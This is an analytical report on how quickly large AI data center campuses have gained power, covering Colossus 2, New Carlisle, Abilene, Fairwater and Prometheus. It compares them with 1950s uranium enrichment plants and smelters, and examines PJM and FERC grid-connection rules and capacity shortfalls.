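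For the next stage, Meta chose weatherproof aluminum-framed tents, which, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*, are quicker to put up than ordinary buildings. To power the tents, the pipeline company Williams is supplying batteries and two gas plants, which Cleanview rates at 200 MW each.

At Meta's Prometheus site, the tents were built faster than the power plants that supply them. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes infrared drone video from August 31, 2026, that showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents beside the southern plant. This matches the share of that plant's turbine capacity that was running, about 69%. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished but had no power. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 676 MW on November 30, based on documents indicating that both plants would be completed in late 2026. Six of the northern tents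 depend on a third plant, expected in 2028.

### New Carlisle and Abilene

Amazon started clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024 and had seven buildings running 16 months later. In October 2025 the head of its cloud business said that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were operating in Indiana, roughly the number those seven buildings would hold. Four more buildings were running by December, another five by March 2026 and another two by October. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* mentions backup generators but no main power plant, so the campus probably gets its electricity from the grid. Each increase in power followed the completion of more buildings, which suggests that the speed of construction determined how fast the campus grew.

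The last increase, which took New Carlisle over 1 GW, is the least certain. In June the final two buildings had roofs, but the generators and cooling equipment around them were unfinished. Epoch AI estimated that the buildings would start operating on October 19, allowing its usual five months from roof to operation plus four more for the remaining work. If they started later than that, the campus was still at 910 MW, behind Colossus 2, when the November ranking came out.

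The developer Crusoe cleared land at Abilene in May 2024 and began putting up the first two buildings that September. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that both were operational within 12 months. Epoch AI instead dates the start of operations at the second building to December 2025, because Crusoe's announcement didn't clearly cover both buildings and construction equipment still surrounded the second.

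Abilene's 200 MW substation predated the campus. The site then added ten gas turbines, and the on-site plant appeared complete in March 2026. Epoch AI described the supply that spring as a mix of on-site gas and grid power, including local wind.

For most of 2026, power equipment at Abilene seems to have been in place before the buildings that would use it were finished. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from outside in March, but Oracle said on April 22 that only 200 MW was operational. In July the last four buildings were still unfinished, although the 1 GW substation looked ready. Oracle confirmed six buildings in September but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI counts those two from November 1 because it assumes they took about as long to finish as Building 3.

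### The Fairwater sites

Microsoft's Fairwater campuses took longer to bring their first capacity online, but added it in large blocks. The Atlanta campus, in nearby Fayetteville, opened two buildings with 321 MW in October 2025, 30 months after land clearing began. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) also dates the start of operations to October. A second pair of buildings brought the site to 636 MW in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* records that one of them already had its roof and mechanical equipment in February, so finishing and testing it took another four months.

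Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta runs on grid power. Microsoft considers the local grid reliable enough to avoid the expense of backup generators, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Announces Fairwater, Its AI Superfactory Located in Atlanta*. The company uses software and on-site energy storage to smooth out changes in the computers' demand.

The first building in Wisconsin started operating in April 2026, 33 months after land clearing, with 369 MW of IT power. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on large computing systems, describes the site as a 450 MW project. The figures roughly agree if his is for facility power, since 369 MW at a PUE of 1.2 comes to 443 MW.

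The regional grid operator, MISO, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in the area in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. If that much power was available, the grid did not limit the site. Microsoft's 2025 pause in construction and its redesign of the later buildings are more likely to have limited it.

### Megawatts added per year

The averages below run from groundbreaking to each site's latest step before November 6, 2026. The last column covers the 12 months up to that date. All figures are for IT power.

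| Campus | Months to first power | Average MW per year since groundbreaking | MW added in the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 8 | 730 | 707 |
| New Carlisle | 16 | 390 | 639 |
| Abilene | 16 | 340 | 721 |
| Colossus 1 | 4 | 270 | Already at full size |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 30 | 200 | 315 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 33 | 130 | 369 |
| Prometheus | 42 | 110 | 395 |

Campuses varied about tenfold in how long they took to get their first power, but only a little more than twofold in how much power they added in the latest year. Existing buildings and on-site turbines saved SpaceXAI a lot of time at the start. Once a campus was running, its growth depended mostly on how many buildings the developer was finishing at once. Abilene added slightly more power than Colossus 2 over the year, although it had taken twice as long to get its first power.

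Prometheus' average is misleadingly low because Meta started its oldest buildings in 2022. If the November 30 step happened on time, the campus added about 600 MW in a little over a year.

The three leaders each added 640 to 720 MW of IT power in a year, or roughly 0.8 to 1.0 GW of facility power. By the later estimate of 1,246 MW, Colossus 2 added about 1 GW of IT power in 13 months. These rates are probably better than a typical developer could expect, because the table includes only campuses that got power and omits developers still waiting for a grid connection.

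### The November 2025 schedule

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five campuses to pass 1 GW between January and July 2026. That forecast was for facility power, so the later IT power figures must be converted to facility power before they can be compared with it. For Abilene, the conversion uses an estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building. For New Carlisle, it uses a PUE of about 1.2, which the campus's air permit implies. For the other three, the table gives a range based on PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4, the two default values in Epoch AI's method.

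| Campus | Expected to pass 1 GW | Facility power on November 6, 2026 | Estimated date of passing 1 GW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Jan 2026 | 1.2 GW | Mar 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2026 | 1.1–1.3 GW | Jun 2026 | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Mar 2026 | 0.8–0.9 GW | None projected | – |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.6–0.7 GW | Jan–Jul 2027 | 8–14 months |
| Abilene | Jul 2026 | 1.2 GW | Nov 2026 | 4 months |

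Two of the five campuses had passed 1 GW by the end of July, and a third probably had by early November. The forecast would have looked much worse if compared with IT power, because only New Carlisle would have passed 1 GW by early November, nine months late.

New Carlisle's two-month delay is within the usual error in the dates. The four-month delays at Colossus 2 and Abilene are probably real, though each is uncertain by months. They are also large for such a short forecast. Epoch AI published the schedule only three months before Colossus 2's expected date, and the site was still four months late.

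Fairwater Atlanta missed for a different reason. Its second pair of buildings opened about three months late, and the finished campus was also smaller than expected. Epoch AI had already called it "borderline 1 GW". Two more buildings are under construction there, but it isn't known whether Microsoft will use them.

Prometheus is furthest behind, mainly because its tents had to wait for gas plants. Meta was aiming for 1 GW of operational AI computing there by the end of 2026, according to measuredai, but Epoch AI doesn't expect 1 GW of IT power until 2028.

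The first building at Fairwater Wisconsin opened in April 2026, a month later than Epoch AI had forecast. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the full campus would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027, but the current projection is 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2.

### The seven-month doubling

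In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The estimate comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of about ten successive records, so it is sensitive to errors in any of them. When the researchers randomly changed the capacities and dates in 1,000 simulations, the middle 90% of growth rates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which corresponds to doubling times of about ten and five months.

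Some of the underlying records have since changed. In the June table, Prometheus set the record twice, in February and May 2026, reaching 760,000 H100-equivalents in May. Epoch AI now puts the site at 419,000 from January until late August, too low for a record. New Carlisle's March record of 686,000 therefore stood until mid-June, when Fairwater Atlanta reached 769,000 and Colossus 2 reached 1.11 million within a day of each other.

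In the June table, Colossus 2's record was still a projection for July 1. Epoch AI later confirmed that it occurred on June 15. The table also listed New Carlisle as reaching 820,000 on June 21, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, shows that step on October 19, too late to be a record.

The corrections barely affect the trend. Between September 2024 and June 2026, the record rose from 100,000 to 1.11 million H100-equivalents, doubling about every six months. Extending the period to early November lengthens the doubling time to about seven and a half months, because there was no new record after June.

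Power grew more slowly than computing, because newer chips do more computation per watt. IT power grew about 2.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months, from 139 MW at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1,037 MW at New Carlisle in October 2026. Colossus 2's later figure of 1,246 MW gives nearly the same rate. Growth will probably be slower for a while. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

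## Earlier industrial sites that drew a gigawatt or more

Three American uranium enrichment plants, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, each drew more than a gigawatt decades before the AI campuses of 2026 did. A few aluminum smelters also use that much.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that reactors and weapons need, and enrichment raises that share. All three plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps a uranium gas through a porous barrier that the lighter uranium-235 molecules cross slightly more easily. *The Oak Ridge Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (Jordan, 1967) explains that one pass raises the ratio of uranium-235 to the heavier form by at most 0.43%. Reaching 90% therefore takes about 3,000 stages in series, each with its own compressor.

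The compressors used most of the electricity. According to the Portsmouth Virtual Museum's *Uranium Enrichment*, the Portsmouth plant had 4,020 stages, and the 640 largest had 3,300-horsepower (about 2.5 MW) motors. If each of those 640 stages had one motor running at full rating, those motors alone would have needed about 1.6 GW.

### Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs, but it used less than a gigawatt during the war. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer in charge, later wrote that it had used one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, checked this against the records and found average use of 269 MW in August 1945, less than 1% of the national total. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the site's roughly one-eighth share of TVA's capacity.

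Oak Ridge's power draw passed a gigawatt after the Korean War began in 1950 and the government expanded production of nuclear material. On December 1, 1950, President Truman asked Congress for money to start a coal plant at nearby Kingston, and he signed the appropriation five weeks later. The Tennessee Valley Authority's *The Kingston Steam Plant* (1965) records that construction began in April 1951. The first unit was in commercial operation in February 1954 and the ninth in December 1955. By then the plant could generate 1,600 MW, and all of its net output went to Oak Ridge.

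TVA first designed Kingston for four units, with room for six. It changed the layout when the forecasts rose, and Congress funded the additional units in three further acts. The last unit took 28 months from funding to operation.

### Paducah

The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that ran the nuclear program, approved the Paducah site in October 1950. That fall it asked TVA for 1,000 MW. A few months later it gave half the order to Electric Energy, Inc., a new private company, which built a coal plant across the Ohio River at Joppa, Illinois. TVA built the Shawnee plant on the Kentucky side.

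Shawnee's first unit started in April 1953, 27 months after Congress funded it. Congress first funded four units and later two more. The Commission then asked for another 705 MW at Paducah during construction, so TVA added four more, bringing Shawnee to ten units and 1,350 MW. The last one started in October 1956. According to the National Park Service's *Shawnee Steam Plant* (2016), Joppa went millions of dollars over its estimate and its first unit was many weeks late. That account relies partly on a former TVA chairman, who was not neutral about a private competitor.

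The enrichment plant began producing in 1952, before Shawnee was running, so its first power must have come from existing power stations. The Department of Energy's *Paducah Background* gives the plant's peak use as 3,000 MW, the highest figure for any of the three sites, but doesn't date it. Elsewhere the department says that Paducah's four switchyards could support 3,000 MW, so the figure may be closer to a capacity than to a measured draw.

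TVA's sales are better evidence of actual use. The National Park Service puts TVA's output at 29.9 billion kilowatt-hours in 1954 and reports that the Commission was using half of TVA's electricity by 1955. If output was at least as high in 1955, the Commission used at least about 15 billion kilowatt-hours of TVA power that year, an average of 1.7 GW, most of it presumably for Oak Ridge and Paducah. This estimate excludes whatever Joppa supplied.

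### Portsmouth

The Commission relied entirely on private utilities for the third plant. It chose the Portsmouth site in August 1952, partly for its power supply, according to the Department of Energy's *Portsmouth Plant History*. Fifteen utilities formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) that October, and two weeks later OVEC signed a 25-year contract with the Commission.

The Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) and its subsidiary built two coal plants, Kyger Creek in Ohio (1,086 MW) and Clifty Creek in Indiana (1,304 MW). Both began operating in 1955. OVEC describes them as the largest power plants that private industry had ever built. The enrichment plant was completed in March 1956, 43 months after its site was chosen.

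A 1956 agreement called for continuous delivery of 1,950 MW. The two power plants had about 440 MW more capacity than that, roughly the output of two of their eleven units, so they could meet this requirement despite some breakdowns. Ohio Valley Electric Corporation also lists 705 circuit miles of 345-kilovolt lines, which connected the plants to each other and to several neighboring utilities' networks.

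The table compares the three projects. The times include building the power stations as well as the enrichment plants.

| Site | Power | Power stations built for it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,600 MW from Kingston by 1955 | Kingston, 1,600 MW | 4.9 years from first funding to last unit |
| Paducah | 1,705 MW requested in the early 1950s, 3,000 MW reported peak | Shawnee, 1,350 MW, and Joppa | 6 years from choice of site to last Shawnee unit |
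| Portsmouth | 1,950 MW contracted | Kyger Creek and Clifty Creek, 2,390 MW | 3.6 years from choice of site to finished plant |

### Aluminum smelters

A smelter makes aluminum by passing a large electric current through molten material in long rows of cells. Companies usually publish a smelter's output in tonnes, which converts to average power:

average power = tonnes per year × electricity per tonne ÷ hours per year

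Modern aluminium smelters use roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of metal. The Alba smelter in Bahrain, one of the world's largest, makes about 1.6 million tonnes a year, which takes about 22 million megawatt-hours, or an average of 2.6 GW. This estimate covers only the smelting, so the whole site probably uses somewhat more. Alba generates most of its power in its own gas-fired plants.

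Aluminum smelters also shaped the power system that later supplied Oak Ridge. Around the start of the Second World War, Congress authorized the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to build a series of dams, largely to meet the aluminum industry's expected needs. The aluminum company Alcoa ran its own 12 hydroelectric plants in the region at TVA's direction and in return received a uniform amount of power, according to TVA, so its supply did not vary with river flow.

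### How these loads compare with an AI campus

Enrichment plants and smelters run day and night at close to constant power, which makes them easy for a coal plant to supply. An AI campus draws power less steadily. Epoch AI estimates that average draw is 60–80% of capacity, so a campus with Portsmouth's 1,950 MW would average about 1.2–1.6 GW. Its demand can also change within seconds when a training job starts, pauses or fails.

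Enrichment plants could tolerate long cuts in power. *Centrifuge Enrichment* (Staats, 1978), a report by the head of Congress's audit office, describes how the Department of Energy let a supplier redirect some of the plants' power to other customers in the severe winter of 1976–77. During a coal strike a year later, the department cut production by 68%, but it had a stockpile of enriched uranium to draw on.

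Smelters have much less room to cut their power use. They can reduce it for an hour or two, but after several hours without power the metal begins to solidify in the cells, and restarting the cells can take months.

Technically, a training run tolerates interruption well, because it can resume from a saved copy of the model. Serving customers is harder to interrupt. In Staats' figures for a proposed new diffusion plant, electricity made up 61% of the cost of enrichment, so an idle plant avoided most of its costs. An AI company, by contrast, has already spent most of its money on chips, which lose value whether or not they are running.

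The leading AI campuses have added power about as fast as Kingston did. Kingston went from zero to 1,600 MW in 22 months, or almost 900 MW a year, and the three leading AI campuses each added roughly 0.8 to 1.0 GW of facility power in the year to November 2026. But Kingston's first unit came 33 months after construction began, while Colossus 2 had its first computers running in eight months. The AI developers saved time by using existing grid capacity or installing gas turbines, which are much quicker to build than a large coal plant.

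### Who paid, and who was left with the power plants

Congress paid for Kingston and Shawnee, at $198 million and $217 million. The private utilities paid for Portsmouth's power plants, relying on a 25-year contract with the federal government. In every case, the government took on much of the risk that the demand would not last. An AI company that wants new generating capacity has to pay for it, or persuade a utility and its regulator that the company will still be a customer in 20 years.

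That risk became real in fiscal 1983, when the government expected to take only 1,752 MW of the 3,165 MW it had contracted for under its main agreement for Oak Ridge and Paducah (GAO, 1983). Portsmouth stopped enriching uranium in 2001, and its power contract ended two years later. Paducah stopped in 2013 and now uses about 10 MW, although Brookfield and NextEra plan to build an AI campus there with 4.6 GW of dedicated generation (Patel, 2026, *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*).

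OVEC's two coal plants kept running after the only purpose they were built for had ended. The utilities backing them had agreed to share the plants' output and costs, and later extended that agreement to 2040. In E&E News' *Two 1950s coal plants defy financial gravity along the Ohio River*, a Sierra Club campaigner calls the agreement the main reason the plants are still running. A utility that builds plants for one very large AI customer could likewise have decades of payments left after the customer leaves. But the OVEC plants could at least sell to the wider grid, because the 345-kilovolt lines already connected them to it.

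### Could anyone repeat it?

The enrichment plants show that engineers using 1950s equipment could deliver about 2 GW to one industrial site around the clock and build the generation for it in about four years. Supplying electricity to a 2 GW or even a 3 GW campus has precedent, but a 5 or 10 GW campus would be well beyond any of these examples.

These earlier sites are much weaker evidence about how quickly a developer could get that power today. TVA chose the Kingston site by comparing four locations on factors such as land, road and rail access, cooling water, coal and transmission. The work had the priority of a national defense program, and a single federal customer could commit to buying the power for decades. A private developer now has to go through the grid operator's connection process and obtain air permits, often against organized opposition.

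In the 1970s, even the government could not repeat its earlier success. In fiscal 1977 its three enrichment plants ran at 80% of capacity because it could not get enough power, and it did not expect a full supply until 1985. In the first half of fiscal 1977, delays to two nuclear plants that one supplier was building reduced the government's production by about 14% from what it had expected.

The government also wanted to expand Portsmouth with another diffusion plant, which would have needed the output of at least three 1,000 MW power plants. The utility it was negotiating with would consider the project only through a new subsidiary whose debt the government guaranteed. Under Ohio's 1972 law on siting power plants, the utility would have had to apply for licenses at least two years before it planned to start construction. The state could approve the plants only after a public hearing and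 only if it found that they would meet air and water standards.

In April 1977 President Carter chose gas centrifuges over diffusion for the expansion, partly because centrifuges, which spin the uranium to separate it, would need about 96% less electricity. The Department of Energy also expected them to be about 30% cheaper per unit of enrichment and easier to improve. No one had used them commercially in the United States, but Staats said the risk might be worth taking, and gave the difficulty of getting power for a diffusion plant as one reason.

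That failed expansion is probably a better guide to a 2030 campus than the original plants. Financing and licensing were serious obstacles even though the customer was the same and the site already had a large power supply and high-voltage lines. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI developers can use gas turbines and batteries on site, as SpaceXAI did at Colossus 2. They can also build several smaller campuses, if they are willing to split the work between them. The government lacked that option because gaseous diffusion was uneconomic in small plants, according to Staats' report.

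## How a campus gets a grid connection, and how long it takes

A developer who wants 1 GW from the American grid has to apply, wait while engineers study the request, pay for new equipment and wait for it to be built. The study can take from about two months to two years, and new transmission lines often take longer. Even a finished connection is of limited use if the region has too few power plants. PJM has proposed a faster study process that would open in late 2027. A developer who applied then could have 1 GW by the end of 2030 only if the upgrades took no more than about two years to build.

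### From application to first power

The developer normally applies to the utility that owns the nearby transmission lines. Utilities have traditionally handled every such request themselves, however large, according to ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers. At AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Meta's Prometheus campus, the developer files an application online and pays for a load study. If the project goes ahead, the developer later supplies details of how the computers' power demand behaves, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*. Utilities usually also want evidence of site control, the legal right to build on the land.

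Applying for a grid connection is cheap for a campus that costs billions of dollars. SPP, the grid operator for much of the central plains, charges a $10,000 fee and takes a $100,000 deposit for its main study, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). It takes another $200,000 if the site needs a detailed simulation of fast electrical disturbances.

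For the load study, engineers add the campus to a computer model of the grid. They check whether any line or transformer would overload, or voltage would drop too far, both in normal operation and after a failure such as the loss of a line. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* reports that FERC wants these studies to take no more than 60 to 90 days. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* gives much longer times for PJM.

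| Process | Study time |
|---|---|
| FERC's target for large loads | 60–90 days |
| SPP, for a load paired with its own generation | 90 days |
| Some other existing large-load processes | About 9 months |
| PJM, proposed joint study of loads and generators | 12 months |
| PJM, current process | 2 years |

PJM's two-year figure seems to describe its own queue, which handles power plants and requests for new long-term transmission service. A campus that buys electricity through its local utility can avoid that queue, because the utility studies the request itself and notifies PJM of the new load. FERC found that PJM's rules contained no specific study requirements for large loads, so the wait depends heavily on the utility.

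The study lists the upgrades needed and estimates how much each will cost and how long it will take. The upgrades can be expensive. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in demand in Dominion's part of PJM, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment. At that rate, a 1 GW campus would require about $1.2 billion. Buckeye had a reason to emphasize the cost, because its members help pay for PJM's lines.

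A customer in PJM's queue then signs an agreement for transmission service and, where necessary, agreements to build and pay for upgrades. The utility may also ask for security, such as cash or a bank guarantee, in case the campus is never built. Grid operators are now trying to move more of this risk onto the customer. SPP has proposed capping the upgrade costs shared by customers across its region at $25 million per delivery point, or $500,000 per megawatt if that is less, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). A 1 GW campus with a single delivery point would reach the $25 million limit. If its upgrades cost $1.2 billion, the requesting customer would be responsible for about 98% of that.

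Construction times vary widely. At Abilene, the 1 GW substation looked ready 26 months after Crusoe started clearing the land. TVA announced that Colossus 2 was connected about three months after its board approved the request, though some work may have begun earlier. A campus that needs new long-distance lines can wait far longer. SPP offers large loads temporary service for up to seven years while they wait for upgrades or power plants, which suggests that some waits could last well into the 2030s.

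The last stage is energization, when the utility switches on the supply. PJM's transmission owners told FERC that many data centers start well below their eventual demand, as Abilene did. A developer can start with whatever power the existing lines can spare and add more as upgrades are finished. The grid operator may also set conditions for daily operation. SPP, for example, requires live data from each large load and the ability to disconnect it remotely. It also limits changes in demand to 20 MW a minute unless it directs otherwise, so a 1 GW campus would need 50 minutes to go from zero to full power.

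### Separate queues for loads and generators

A campus and a power plant may go through different procedures even when they connect to the same substation. In PJM, the campus usually applies to the utility, while the plant applies to PJM.

PJM studies power plants in groups it calls cycles. Each cycle has an application phase, three rounds of study and a final phase for negotiating agreements. After each round, developers reach a decision point. A plant's developer pays the full cost of any upgrade that PJM would not have needed without the plant.

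The utility usually plans the upgrades for a campus as part of its local transmission plan. PJM checks only that these local projects do not make the wider system less reliable. The cost goes to the utility's zone, so other customers there can pay part of it unless a contract or a state regulator prevents that.

Separate procedures made sense when new loads were small. A developer who wants to build a campus and a power plant together now has to wait for two studies that cover some of the same lines and may use different assumptions. ESIG argues that the existing regional processes are no longer enough to keep the grid reliable, and that utilities and grid operators need to share data and models. White & Case reports that some grid operators are trying to keep up with data centers by relying increasingly on fast reviews meant for urgent reliability problems.

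Grid operators have created some shortcuts for generators. SPP has a separate study for a plant that serves only a particular large load and is no more than two substations from it. PJM now has a fast track for up to 10 large generation projects a year, described in Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026). FERC accepted it in June 2026. These shortcuts help a campus only if a shortage of generation is delaying it.

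### How utilities plan for new load

A utility starts planning upgrades with a forecast of total demand, usually for the next 10 or 20 years. It cannot plan for one campus at a time, because each new load changes how much power the surrounding lines can carry for the next one. PJM combines its utilities' forecasts into one for the region. It expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that.

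Local forecasts can change even more. AES Ohio expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak demand. ComEd, the utility for the Chicago area, told PJM to expect another 11 GW by 2040, 6 GW more than it had reported a year earlier. A utility that builds for such a forecast may spend billions on lines for campuses that never open, but if it waits for certainty, the campuses that do open will have no supply. PJM's new registry of large loads, which FERC approved in October, should help a little. It will record each site's location, power supply and expected growth, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

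Utilities that own power plants also prepare a resource plan, which sets out the plants they intend to build, buy from or close, and the state regulator reviews it. In states such as Ohio, where local utilities no longer own most power plants, the region relies on PJM's capacity market to attract new ones.

The utility plans local transmission lines, and the grid operator plans larger ones that serve several utilities. A single campus may need only local upgrades, but several campuses in the same area can create a need for a regional line. PJM divides half the cost of its largest regional lines according to each zone's share of peak demand, and the other half according to how much each zone is expected to use the line. After PJM decides that a line is necessary, the state still has to approve the route before anyone can build it.

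### Why an approved line may not serve a campus in 2030

AEP Ohio faced this uncertainty in a study, reported in November 2025, of how much new data center load its grid could support. Its engineers started with PJM's model of the grid in the summer of 2030 and added the large loads expected in AEP Ohio's territory and at neighboring utilities (AEP Ohio, 2025). PJM had predicted voltage problems in central Ohio and asked companies to propose solutions. It had not yet chosen one, so the engineers assumed it would choose a proposal from AEP's transmission affiliate.

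The power available to a campus in 2030 therefore depended partly on a project that PJM had not approved. If PJM approved a line in June 2026, the builder would have four years to obtain state permission, acquire land, order equipment and finish construction before the summer of 2030. A one-year delay would leave the campuses that depended on the line without firm power until 2031. If PJM chose a different solution, it might fix the voltage problem but leave less spare capacity at the substation a developer wanted to use.

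A line finished on time could still have no spare capacity. The AEP study counted loads the utility already knew about in 2025, including data centers with earlier rights to power. A developer who applied in 2026 would need a new study, which might show that the earlier customers had taken all the capacity.

Plans also change after a utility has started spending money. In a 2025 case involving Potomac Edison, FERC let the company recover the cost of a local project that PJM's regional plan had replaced. A campus waiting for the original line could have to start again with a different connection date. The most reliable evidence that a site will have power by 2030 is therefore a line already under construction and a contract that gives the campus a share of the line's capacity.

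### The shortage of power plants in PJM

A campus can have all the wires it needs and still be in a region without enough generation. PJM tries to prevent such shortages by holding auctions in which it pays power plants to be available during a future "delivery year", which runs from June to May. Customers can also earn these payments by agreeing to reduce demand when PJM needs them to.

The auction for 2028/29, held in July 2026, secured 138,318 MW. Utilities that arrange their own supply outside the auction brought the total to 149,182 MW. PJM (2026) said this was 6,831 MW (about 4%) below its reliability requirement. The shortfall is roughly what five 1.3 GW campuses would need, before any allowance for reserves. The previous auction fell about 6,500 MW short, which was the first time the region as a whole had missed its requirement.

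PJM may still have enough electricity in 2028 despite the shortfall, because it expects reserves of 14.7%. It sets its requirement so that supply should fall short of demand only once in ten years, and missing that requirement leaves it with less protection if demand is unusually high or several plants fail. PJM had a difficult week even in October 2026, when warm weather arrived while plants were closed for maintenance. The Department of Energy issued an emergency order letting it call on extra generation, including customers' backup generators as a last resort.

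PJM's main remedy is a one-time "backstop procurement", which would offer new capacity contracts of up to 15 years. The normal auction pays for only one year at a time, which gives a developer little certainty when borrowing to build a plant. PJM proposed to pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, compared with the auction's price cap of $325. At the higher price, 1 GW of capacity would cost about $200 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of a gigawatt of AI chips, so AI companies could probably afford new power plants but would have difficulty getting them built in time.

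PJM planned to start taking bids on September 30, 2026. One day earlier, FERC accepted most of the design but suspended it for five months, according to The National Law Review. FERC was not satisfied with how PJM would divide the costs among utility zones, or with the proposed collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt. It also questioned who would remain responsible for the contracts if a utility left PJM.

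PJM filed a revised proposal on October 29. Costs would now depend on how much each zone's large loads grow between the summer of 2026 and 2028/29. PJM also lowered the collateral rate, removed an exemption for some municipal and cooperative utilities, and made companies that buy power for customers responsible for their share of the costs if they leave. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives a new timetable, with bids from March 1 to 28, 2027, and results on May 10.

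The procurement could also be much smaller than PJM first planned, because much of the apparent shortage depends on data centers that do not exist yet. PJM will recalculate the shortfall before buying anything, and utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*), which would be less than a tenth of the original target.

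PJM's independent market monitor estimates that including forecast data center demand in four auctions raised capacity costs by $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). In late November, Ohio's consumer advocate and several others asked FERC to stop PJM from holding its December auction (Monterose, 2026, *Watchdogs Urge FERC To Address Data Center Cost Concerns*). PJM's board refused to delay it, arguing that the region was already short of capacity and that buying less would make the grid less reliable.

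The monitor and the board may both be right, the monitor about the cost and the board about the risk, because a forecast can be too high overall while several very large campuses go ahead on schedule. The backstop offers those campuses limited help, since plants that win contracts don't have to operate until the 2032/33 delivery year. Any extra generation that PJM needs in 2030 will probably have to come from plants that developers are already building, upgrades to existing plants or generation that the campuses supply themselves.

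### FERC's six orders and the operators' replies

Because connection studies were slow and inconsistent, the Department of Energy asked FERC in October 2025 for national rules standardizing how loads of 20 MW or more connect to the interstate grid. FERC took a narrower approach, issuing six orders on June 18, 2026, to PJM, SPP, MISO and the grid operators in California, New York and New England.

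FERC suggested defining a large load as any new commercial or industrial site that has a peak demand of at least 50 MW and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. It wanted clearer applications, faster studies, and financial commitments that increase as a project moves forward. It also wanted to protect other customers from having to pay for a campus's upgrades, improve procedures for generation near a large load, and create new services for loads that can reduce their demand.

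The legal basis for the orders is that a load study determines which transmission upgrades a region will build, and FERC regulates the rates that pay for them. States still control retail electricity sales, where data centers go, and permission to build lines. White & Case doubts that this fully resolves the disagreement between FERC and the states. Opponents could also question whether comments from a national proceeding are enough evidence to find a particular operator's rules unfair.

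PJM and its transmission owners had until August 17 to respond, but they could ask for a delay of up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development*. The full delay ended on a Sunday, November 15, and PJM filed the next day. By December 1, all six operators had filed proposals. Holland & Knight's comparison shows how much they differ:

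| Grid operator | Main changes proposed |
|---|---|
| PJM | One 12-month study for loads and generators |
| SPP | Keep its existing large-load study and limit the region's share of upgrade costs |
| MISO | Standard agreements for recovering upgrade costs, with security and a public dashboard |
| New York | New study procedures and several levels of grid service |
| California | Utilities keep the lead, with an interim connection for flexible loads |
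| New England | Customers who want firm service must bring new power supply |

Under New England's proposal, a campus could not get firm service until it had arranged new power supply. SPP's approach is probably the fastest for a developer who is ready now, because its large-load study already exists. None of the new proposals would make a major transmission line faster to build.

### The earliest date under PJM's proposed study

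PJM's proposed Fast Energization Process would replace three full studies with a two-round screening followed by one full study. The Vanguard USA reports that PJM expects this to be twice as fast as the current process. PJM would also study a campus and its power plant together, to avoid planning an upgrade for one that the other makes unnecessary.

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board that combining the studies could complicate the process and lengthen delays. The concern is reasonable for a campus that needs only a simple load study, because problems with other companies' power plants could hold up the whole group. Twelve months is also much longer than the 60 to 90 days that FERC considers sufficient for a large load. The joint study is more attractive to a developer bringing new generation, who would otherwise wait for both studies.

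PJM asked FERC to rule within 120 days, by March 16, 2027. The new study would begin later, once PJM has made enough progress on the first cycle of its current process. PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027.

If the 12 months began as soon as the window opened, the study would finish in late November 2028. That is the earliest plausible energization date for a campus that needed no upgrades and had already built its own substation. Construction after the study would push the date back:

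| Time needed for upgrades | Earliest full connection |
|---|---|
| None | Late November 2028 |
| 1 year | Late November 2029 |
| 2 years | Late November 2030 |
| 4 years | Late November 2032 |

These dates are optimistic because they allow no time for the application window, contract negotiations or delays. A campus might get some power sooner through an interim service if it agreed to reduce its demand when the grid was under strain.

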